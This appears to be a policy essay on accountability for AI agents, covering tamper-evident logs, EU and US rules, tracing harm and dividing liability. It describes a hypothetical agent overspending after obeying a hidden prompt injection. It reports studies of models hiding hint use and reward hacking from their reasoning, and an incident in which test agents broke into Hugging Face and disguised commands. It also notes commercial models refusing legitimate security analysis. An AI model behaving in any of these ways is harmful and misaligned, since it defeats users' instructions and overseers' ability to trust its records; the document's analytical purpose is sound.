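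Engineers mostly use these traces to find faults, and the usual settings can make the traces poor evidence. By default, traces that follow OpenTelemetry's guidelines for AI omit the text of prompts and replies because it may be sensitive, so entry 3 might not include the hidden passage. Busy companies often keep only a sample of their traces. Keeping one in a hundred is enough to find a slow server, but there would be a 99% chance of losing the trace of Dana's booking.

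### Detecting changes to a log

Tessel controls the log and may have a reason to change it. After Dana complains, an employee could edit entry 2 so that the search appears to have had a $900 limit. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain.

A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

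h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))

Here h_i is the fingerprint for entry i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. For Dana's booking, the system calculates h_1 from entry 1 and h_0, then h_2 from entry 2 and h_1, and so on. The last fingerprint, h_5, therefore depends on all five entries.

If the employee changes entry 2, anyone who recalculates its fingerprint will get a different value from the stored h_2. The employee can replace h_2 as well, but the system calculated h_3 from the old h_2, so h_3 will no longer match. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate h_2, h_3, h_4 and h_5. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be consistent.

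Someone outside Tessel therefore needs a copy of the latest fingerprint. If Tessel sends h_5 to an independent company at 10:02, the employee can still rewrite the log, but its last fingerprint will no longer match the outside copy. The copy would also expose the deletion of entry 5, which could otherwise go unnoticed because the remaining four entries still form a valid chain. The independent company sees only 64 characters and learns nothing about Dana's trip.

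A mismatch proves that the log has changed, but it doesn't show which entry changed or what it contained before. The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when Tessel sent it. If Tessel sends one fingerprint a day, at midnight, an employee can rewrite that day's bookings before then without causing a mismatch.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the system never logged, or an entry that was false from the start. If Tessel's agent read the Quillon's listing without recording it, the payment would become entry 3 and every fingerprint would still match. Other companies' records can expose some of these gaps. Roomquay's server, for example, would show that Tessel's agent opened the listing at 10:00:31. Tessel could also prevent unlogged tool calls by sending them all through a separate program that logs each one before carrying it out.

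Privacy law may later require Tessel to delete Dana's details, and deleting them from an entry would break the chain. Engineers can avoid this by storing the details separately and logging only a fingerprint computed from the details and a random string, as in selective disclosure. Tessel can then delete the details and the string without breaking the chain.

### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence?

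The five entries show that the agent read the hidden passage and then paid, but not that the passage caused the payment. A line of the agent's written reasoning between entries 3 and 4, such as "the traveller has lifted the limit", would seem to show that it did, if the reasoning reflects what drove the decision.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint, so longer reasoning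 was not a sign of fuller disclosure.

The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six sets of tasks, they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

The models could use these hints without writing anything about them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later ran a similar experiment with hints that took several steps to work out, and the models almost always revealed in their reasoning that they had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be a more reliable record of complicated plans than of simple influences, such as the hidden passage in the hotel listing.

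Reasoning can still help catch misconduct. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, also in 2025, had one model look for cheating in another model's programming work. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions. When the researchers then penalized the programming model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, that model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A developer who trains a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning can therefore make the log less useful as evidence.

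These experiments used models that are more than a year old, and the rates may differ for current models. Still, the results suggest that an admission is much stronger evidence than silence. If Tessel's agent wrote that it was spending more because the page had lifted the limit, Dana would have good evidence that the passage caused the payment. But the passage might have caused it even if the agent wrote only about the hotel's excellent reviews. Deployers may not even have the full reasoning to log, because some developers give their customers only a summary. A better test would be to run the agent many times on the stored page, with and without the passage, if Norvane still offered the same version of its model.

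### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer monitor how it works in use.

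Article 12 is specific about only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can recognize people's faces from a distance. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't specify which events are relevant. It doesn't require a hash chain or give people the right to see logs of decisions about them.

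Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Both log-keeping duties cover only logs under the company's control, so if a provider hosts the system and keeps its logs, the deployer may have nothing to show a person who complains.

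Six months may be too short a time to keep logs for the recruiting agent that Chan and colleagues imagined. A company could argue that six months suits the agent's purpose, then delete the logs before anyone has enough decisions to compare.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for hiring, credit and the other listed uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that came into force on July 27 postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all three articles. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Even then,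 these duties would probably not apply to Tessel's agent, because booking hotels isn't a listed high-risk use.

The amendments also give the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers to investigate. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the office can order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it and preserve relevant data. Officials can enter business premises and copy records, and the office can appoint independent auditors to help. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

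With some exceptions, these powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office could therefore supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while national authorities would normally supervise one that Tessel builds on Norvane's model.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

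The United States has no comparable federal rule. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9, 2026. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill followed several incidents in which agents took unauthorized actions during testing, including OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

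The bill announced in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) would give NIST one year to write standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and a continuous inventory of all the agents an organisation runs. They would also explain how to monitor agents in real time, detect prompt injection and withdraw an agent's access at any moment.

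Most organisations could ignore the standards, but the bill would require federal agencies and their contractors to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. This could influence the wider market, since a software company that adds good logs for a government customer can easily offer them to others. Making logs "tamper-proof" is ambitious, however, because a hash chain only makes changes detectable. NIST would therefore have to decide who keeps the outside copies and how often companies must send them.

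The bill is mostly about helping organisations control agents on their own networks. It would help Tessel find a faulty copy of its agent, but neither the Axios report nor Gottheimer's release mentions a customer's right to see the logs. The June draft of Warner's AI AGENT Act would give Dana that right.

### What can outside auditors see?

A log shows what an agent did but not how its developer built and tested the model behind it. Kolt notes that people outside the leading companies have little information about either, and cites a proposal to give auditors access to the models, including their code and training data.

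Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers. An auditor with only this access might never think of the question that makes a model fail. With white-box access, auditors can also examine and modify the model's internal workings. Developers can give them documents such as design records and internal test results too, which the researchers call outside-the-box access.

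However, Kolt says it is unclear how far information about a model helps people understand the agents that run on it. An auditor could examine Norvane's model thoroughly, measure how often it obeys hidden text, and still not know that Tessel lets it make payments without a cap. Audits of developers therefore can't replace deployers' logs.

The first audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will examine developers. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January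 31, 2027, so they will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

A deadline for hiring auditors doesn't determine what they may inspect or publish. The companies will also choose their own auditors, and Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits of large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

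### Privacy and power

As agents do more of people's errands, logs of the agents' activity reveal more about their users' lives. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because agents' activity passes through a few companies. A year of Dana's logs might show where she slept and how much she could afford. Tessel could use them for advertising, thieves could steal them, and a government could demand them.

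Masking card numbers, restricting staff access and deleting logs on schedule all reduce the danger. Tessel could also encrypt each finished log so that only Dana could open it. Dana could then decide whether to use the log in a dispute, but Tessel could no longer search its logs for faults that affect many customers. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts as another option, in which representatives accountable to users would decide how others may use the data.

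Stein and colleagues point out that publishing details of incidents can also help people who want to cause more of them. If Tessel published the exact wording of the hidden passage, other hotels could copy it, so Tessel might share the wording only with other deployers and security researchers.

Some of the proposals for reaching privately run agents would also give large companies more power. A few companies dominate cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring all their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If banks and shops accepted agents only from approved deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if the deployers logged far too much. Chan and colleagues would reduce these risks by starting with voluntary standards and free software that lets anyone add the safeguards. They also suggest concentrating on dangerous tools, such as laboratory services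 that handle pathogens, and on businesses rather than individuals.

### What logging costs

Text logs are cheap to store. If Tessel's agent handles a million bookings a month and each log takes up 200 kilobytes, six months of logs come to 1.2 terabytes. At $23 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, Tessel would pay about $28 a month. Adding 50 screenshots of half a megabyte for each booking would bring the total to about 150 terabytes and the bill to about $3,450 a month, still a small amount for a company of that size.

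The larger expense is staff to secure the logs, answer requests for them and understand them well enough to find a fault. A small deployer may not have anyone who can do this, which is a reason to require less of companies whose agents do low-risk work. Reporting to governments could also reveal business secrets, such as which industries are adopting a product fastest. Stein and colleagues recognize this concern but note that making some of this information public could increase competition.

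### Why companies may prefer to log less

A detailed log can be used against the company that keeps it. Suppose 1,000 customers a year lose $1,500 each in the way Dana did. If all of them could recover their money with complete logs, but only a fifth could with poor logs, Tessel would pay $1.5 million a year in compensation if it kept complete logs and $300,000 if it kept poor ones. The $1.2 million difference is far more than the cost of storage, so a company that cares only about money might keep logs just long enough to fix faults and then delete them.

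Tessel also has reasons to keep good logs. Some customers who complain will have asked for an expensive hotel, and entry 1 would prove it. A log may also show that the fault was in Norvane's model or Roomquay's listing, which would help Tessel recover its losses from them. Kolt argues that consumers are unlikely to trust agents with important tasks if nobody can see what they do. These reasons are strongest for careful companies and may not persuade a company that expects its logs to look bad, which has the most to gain from deleting them.

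A legal minimum, like the EU's six months, limits a company's choice over how long to keep logs. Lawmakers could also reward good records. Chan and colleagues suggest considering safeguards when deciding how liable people are for agents they run themselves. They compare this to a US health privacy law, under which good security practices can reduce fines. If missing logs instead counted against a company in court, deleting them would no longer be an easy defense.

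US aviation law partly separates investigating accidents from assigning blame. It requires many aircraft to carry flight recorders, but it bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Barring the reports makes it easier for airlines to cooperate with investigators, and victims can still use other evidence. Stein and colleagues note that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. A similar rule for AI agents could bar an investigator's report as evidence while still letting Dana use the log. If the rule barred the log too, companies would have less reason to delete it, but Dana would lose her best evidence.

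## Can harm be traced from an agent to someone who must answer for it?

Attribution means tracing an action or harm to a particular agent, and from that agent to a responsible person or company. Even perfect logs don't help a victim who doesn't know which company to ask for them. Attribution depends on three links, any of which can fail even if the others work.

Tracing harm to someone who must answer for it has three parts. The first is identifying the agent that caused the harm, which fails when the agent uses its user's password, carries no label or sends its traffic through somebody else's computer. The second is finding the step that went wrong, such as reading the hidden passage or leaving the $900 limit out of the search. This can fail when logs are missing or when many agents each made a small mistake. The third is reaching whoever must answer for the harm, which fails when the operator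 is anonymous or has gone out of business.

Victims don't always need all three. If the law makes Tessel pay for any harm its agent causes, Dana can claim without knowing which step failed. She does need to know that if she has to prove that somebody was careless.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The victim, the company responsible and outside researchers all published accounts, so readers can follow how the parties traced the attack.

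Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from end to end. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model had powered the agents or who had run them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a Hugging Face customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about odd activity linked to a test of its models' hacking abilities. Nothing yet connected that alert to Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. It added that its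 own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

On July 21, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had driven the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI then let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its records for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have counted the agents from outside. Its own timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions and refers to the attacker as "the agent".

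### Could the victim have named the source alone?

Hugging Face had logs of its own systems. While stopping the intrusion, it also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. This was lucky, since most victims can't expect to get records from a machine they don't own.

That machine could also have led investigators to blame a bystander if they had traced the traffic back only one stage. It belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, who had left it open to the internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face updated its account to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

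OpenAI held nearly all the other evidence: the agents' transcripts, the record of which tests were running, and the preserved files with the stolen credentials. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence was a good reason to contact OpenAI, but it was weaker as proof because an intruder in OpenAI's network could have left the same trace. The credentials were much more convincing because each company had identified them separately. Hugging Face could probably have suspected OpenAI without help, but to be confident it needed OpenAI to search its own records and admit what it found. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it made its disclosure.

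Hugging Face believed that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their test, but after reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked. A victim's logs record what an intruder did, but evidence of why may exist only in the developer's files. That evidence can matter a great deal under laws that depend on intent, though whether US hacking law covers this incident is a separate question.

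Even OpenAI's evidence had defects. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In roughly 7% of them, the agent had at some point disguised one command as another, which a hash chain would not have exposed. METR found only small and obvious experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out that some agents had altered records without leaving a trace.

There was also far too much text for people to read, so METR relied on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR says it might not have noticed if they had lied. Someone who has lost $1,500 could not afford an investigation like this.

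### Finding the faulty agent and the faulty step

All 700 attacking agents ran at OpenAI, so nobody had to work out which was most at fault before naming the company. Tracing responsibility is harder when agents from different companies share a job. If Tessel's search agent passes Dana's booking to another firm's checkout agent, how the loss is divided may depend on which agent made the mistake.

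Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether AI models can find that mistake by reading the logs of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts labelled the failures by hand, which took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the answers before they discussed them.

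The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the mistake in each log by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once identified the agent at fault most often (53.5% of the time), and reading step by step identified the faulty step most often (14.2%). On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no faulty steps.

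Better records help investigators trace failures. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with the full record of each run, including the instructions and messages that every agent received. Earlier logs contained only the agents' outputs. The researchers also kept working copies of the systems, so an investigator could change a step and rerun the rest.

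| Experiment | What the investigating model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Log of the agents' conversation | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record and a working copy to rerun | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The figures from Chen and colleagues are for cases where the model also had the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, the model identified the right step from the full record 26.1% of the time.

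A model can identify the agent responsible for a failure without identifying what that agent did wrong. In one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o picked the right agent in about 60% of cases and the right step in 7%. A company made to pay because a model blamed its agent could fairly object that the model may not have identified the agent's mistake.

Newer and larger models have not solved the problem. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no clear improvement with model size, and commercial models were only modestly better than much smaller ones on long, complex logs. Errors are easier to find when only one agent is involved. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single agents out of its tests because models already found nearly all of their errors in one large collection.

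High scores deserve some suspicion, however, because researchers often build large test collections cheaply by inserting an error into a run and recording where they put it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 such runs. A simple program that looked at the words in each step separately found the error every time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which could read the whole run, found it in 56% to 59% of cases. The inserted errors evidently had recognizable wording, which real mistakes may lack.

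Xu and Gao also trained small models on the collection's answers. The models scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning text after the error. The models had learned to rely on where the agent's written reasoning stopped, a side effect of how the researchers had inserted the errors. Similarly, the method in *ReCast* (2026) ranked the faulty step first 84% of the time on a collection that includes inserted errors, but only 36% and 27% on two sets of failures that agents had produced themselves.

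A tool that is right a third of the time is too unreliable to settle a lawsuit. It could still save an expert many hours, since on one of those two harder sets ReCast ranked the faulty step among its top five candidates 78% of the time. These tools may be more useful to regulators than to victims, because Zhang and colleagues found that the methods correctly identified which agent in a system failed most often, even though they were unreliable about any particular failure.

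### Which mistake counts as the cause?

Tracing harm is difficult partly because experts disagree about which steps were faulty. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every faulty step in 289 logs without being asked to agree. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The researchers argue that several answers can be valid at once, and that earlier tests made models look worse than they are by accepting only one. When they sampled several answers from a model, those answers covered much of the range of expert opinion.

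Which agent gets the blame also depends on how the responsible error is defined. Suppose Tessel's search agent chooses the $2,400 room, and a checkout agent whose job includes checking the budget pays for it anyway. Zhang and colleagues would blame the search agent, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checkout agent, because they treat a failure that a later agent has a duty to catch as recoverable until that agent misses it.

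If different companies run the two agents, who looks responsible depends on the definition chosen. That choice is a judgment about what each company owed Dana, which better log analysis can't settle. Courts face the same problem when a driver speeds in a car whose brakes a mechanic has neglected, and they can hold both responsible.

### What developers disclose

Suppose Dana knows which product made the booking. To show that Norvane or Tessel was careless, she would want to know how they had tested it and what problems they had found. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents and suggests that she would usually find little. Developers published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent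 itself rather than the model underneath.

Most of the 30 agents also don't identify themselves as AI by default to the people and websites they deal with, which makes harm harder to trace to an agent. Almost all the agents depend on models from a few companies, mainly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Identifying an agent may therefore lead to a deployer that knows little about the model, while the model's developer may know little about how the deployer set up the agent.

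The index records what companies publish, and a company may have done tests that it keeps private. A court could order the company to hand over the results, but Dana would have to sue first, without knowing whether they exist.

### Registration in exchange for limited liability

A public register could connect an agent to a responsible party before anything goes wrong. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes one in *Agents, Inc.*, with limited liability as the incentive to register. The title recalls companies, whose founders must register them publicly and in return normally risk only the money they have invested.

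Warner's AI AGENT Act relies instead on access to large platforms. Limited liability could also appeal to people whose agents never need those platforms, such as a consultant who runs an agent on clients' files and fears losing a house over a serious mistake.

A cap on liability limits what victims can recover, but a register with a cap can still leave them better off when they would be unlikely to trace the operator without it. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people lose $1,500 each to a registered agent, and the cap is $500,000. Each gets $500. If the agent were unregistered and each victim had a one-in-five chance of finding its operator and recovering everything, they would get $300 on average. Victims of a well-known company would do worse under the cap, because they could have found the company without a register. Whatever the cap, operators must be able to pay, so a register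 would need to require insurance or a deposit.

Registration would probably have done little to help Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents internally, so a register of agents offered to customers would not have included them. Even if it had, the agents were using other people's credentials and would have been unlikely to show a registration number. A limit on damages would also give fraudsters no reason to register, because they expect never to pay damages.

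### Reporting incidents and keeping evidence

When an agent carries no identifier, investigators have to match what the victim saw with some company's records, and incident reports make this possible. Hugging Face published its disclosure voluntarily, and OpenAI called the next day. OpenAI might have made the connection anyway once it found Hugging Face's credentials, but if a victim doesn't report a break-in, other companies have nothing to compare with their own records.

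OpenAI could have reported earlier. Its monitoring had flagged activity from the same kind of test on June 27, but the staff on duty advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had compromised one of its internal systems. It took the system offline, told the software's maker about the flaw the next day and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A rule would have required a report at that point only if it covered near misses as well as harm to outsiders, because no outsider had yet been harmed.

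In October 2026 a White House group issued a warning after Anthropic disclosed that a false tip had been sent to the police. Police who receive a false tip from an agent may have only the message and an email address, while the company that runs the agent can look up what led to it. That company may not learn that the tip caused trouble unless the police can work out whom to ask.

Reports are of limited use if the evidence is gone, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a duty to preserve it. In the Hugging Face case, preserved files allowed the two companies to compare credentials. Yet stopping an attack can destroy evidence. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. This was sensible security, but it would erase anything on them that nobody had copied. METR's copy of the agents' messages dated from July 20, after agents had gained enough control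 of the system to alter it.

OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model, encrypted it and restricted access. METR therefore couldn't question the model behind most of the attack or run it again under different conditions. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that such reruns help modestly, since a working copy raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. But a rerun can test a suspected cause directly, which a log can't do. A preservation duty could require companies to keep a dangerous model in a secure place where approved investigators can run it. It should also cover the agent's tools and instructions, because a rerun without them wouldn't reproduce the original conditions.

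### Agents that nobody registers

Much of this depends on a company that runs the agent, keeps records and can be found. Someone who privately runs an agent on an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained model) need not register the agent or report anything.

On July 16, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. If a criminal had been running an open-weight model, no security team would have received an alert on July 19 or compared credentials the next day. Identifying the model would have helped little, because anyone who had downloaded it could have been the operator. Investigators would have had to follow rented servers, payments and stolen accounts, as they do with human hackers.

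A ban on unregistered open-weight models would be hard to enforce because copies already exist worldwide. It would also hurt victims who need these models to investigate attacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

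Lawmakers can achieve more through the shops, banks and cloud companies that a homemade agent depends on. These companies could ask who is responsible for the agent, much as Chan and colleagues would have them ask about logs. An agent using a stolen account or an unsecured machine like the one at Modal would avoid that check, so registration has the least effect on the agents whose operators are hardest to find. Victims of those agents can recover money only from someone they can identify, such as an insurer or a company whose carelessness let the agent in.

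## How should liability be divided among developers, deployers and users?

Even if Dana can identify every company involved in her booking, Norvane, Tessel and Roomquay can each argue that one of the others should cover the $1,500.

Kolt gives liability two aims, compensating victims and making companies careful, but a measure can achieve one without the other. A public fund could repay Dana without making any company more careful, while a government fine could make Tessel add a spending cap without repaying Dana. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says liability may be one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm, since it gives companies a financial reason to find risks before they release a system.

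To design such a rule, Kolt asks who should be liable, in what circumstances, and what standard of care they should have to meet.

### Who should be liable?

When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Agents make the problem worse because they add steps between the user's request and the result. In an example from *Acting with AI* (2026), an agent told to book the cheapest flight may search several airlines, compare prices and pay on its own. Kolt cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately add parties to their AI supply chains.

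Kolt prefers to divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards. If courts divided it mainly by blame instead, each company could blame the agent for acting on its own. A party's ability to prevent harm depends on what it knew, for example from safety tests, and on whether it could change the agent's design or operation. Norvane and Tessel are both better able to prevent harm than Dana. But these two tests can point to different companies. If Tessel is a start-up with $50,000 in the bank, it may be the best placed to prevent the loss but the least able to pay for it.

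Another option is to hold whoever controls the agent liable. Kolt warns that this could backfire, quoting Matthew Oliver's point that under agency law, the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely its principal is to be held liable. Applied to software, that rule would reward companies for failing to supervise. Tessel could reduce its liability by removing a spending cap and dismissing the staff who watch the agent, although both changes would make losses like Dana's more likely. Kolt's criterion avoids this because it depends on what a company could have done, whether or not it did it.

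### When should they be liable, and what care should they take?

Under the Restatement of Agency, a principal is liable when an agent commits a wrong that the principal authorized or later approved. The principal is also liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Nobody at Tessel authorized a payment above Dana's limit, but Tessel chose the model and let it make payments without anyone checking them.

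The Restatement limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether this limit suits agents that behave unpredictably. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers the worry exaggerated, because a company need only foresee the kind of harm, not the exact course of events. Tessel may never have imagined white text on a white page, but any company that lets an agent use a credit card can foresee that it may overspend. Herbosch accepts that this argument could weaken as agents become more autonomous and take on more varied tasks.

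Agency law requires agents to take as much care as similar agents normally do, and more if they have special skills. Under this rule, an AI agent specialized in travel would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant that also books hotels. Kolt finds this reasonable at first glance, but warns that OpenAI, Google and other rich developers might avoid building specialized agents to escape the higher standard, leaving them to companies with less money, which might make them less safe. Courts could reduce this effect by judging an agent on the tasks its company advertises, so that a general assistant advertised for booking hotels would have to book them as carefully as a specialist.

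### Negligence, strict, product and vicarious liability

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, offers several kinds of liability. They differ in what the victim must prove and what they encourage companies to do.

| Rule | Must the company be at fault? | What the victim has to prove | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, by failing to take reasonable care | A duty of care, a careless act or omission, and a loss that resulted from it | Reason to take reasonable precautions, but no others |
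| Strict liability | No | The activity caused the loss | Reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to cut back on risky activity |
| Product liability | No for a manufacturing defect; usually yes, in effect, for a bad design or warning | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the loss | Reason to improve designs and warnings |
| Vicarious liability | No, but someone acting for the company must have committed a wrong | The wrong, and its connection to the work | Reason to choose and supervise workers well |

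US courts can decide what care is reasonable with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

Courts usually apply the reasonable care standard narrowly. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In Dana's case, a court would probably ask whether Tessel should have had a spending cap, but would be less likely to ask whether Tessel should have let an agent make payments at all.

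Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as one car in a thousand leaving the factory with a cracked brake disc. Herbosch explains that a mistake arising from a model's general imperfection normally counts as a design defect instead, and courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available. It may also be unclear whether an agent is a product. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) argue that software is partly a product and partly a service, and that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. Services usually come under negligence law. Dana's product claim would probably fail anyway, because product liability doesn't cover purely financial losses and she suffered no injury or property damage. Negligence law sometimes excludes such losses too, so her contract with Tessel may matter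 more than tort law.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs at work, even if the employer was careful. Software can't commit a legal wrong, so a court would have to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it. Gabison and Xian add that employers aren't normally liable in this way for independent contractors, and that courts distinguish contractors from employees partly by how much control the employer has over them. So a deployer could again benefit from supervising its agent less.

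### Proving the cause, and sharing the blame with the user

A victim who sues for negligence must show that carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose better training by Norvane would have prevented 40% of losses like Dana's. She would recover nothing from Norvane, because her loss would probably have happened anyway. Herbosch points to a solution from medical cases, where some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Under this approach, Dana would get 40% of $1,500, or $600.

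Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests shifting part of the burden of proof to developers. If a victim showed that the harm resulted from an agent's departure from industry best practices, a court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved otherwise. Herbosch notes that shifting the burden would also encourage companies to keep careful logs, since they would need evidence to defend themselves.

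Companies can also argue that Dana was partly at fault, for example because she gave an agent her card. Haykel counts four US states and the District of Columbia where a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Another 12 states reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, and 33 do the same but award nothing once that fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. If a court put 10% of the blame on Dana, she would recover $1,350 in most of the country and nothing in Virginia.

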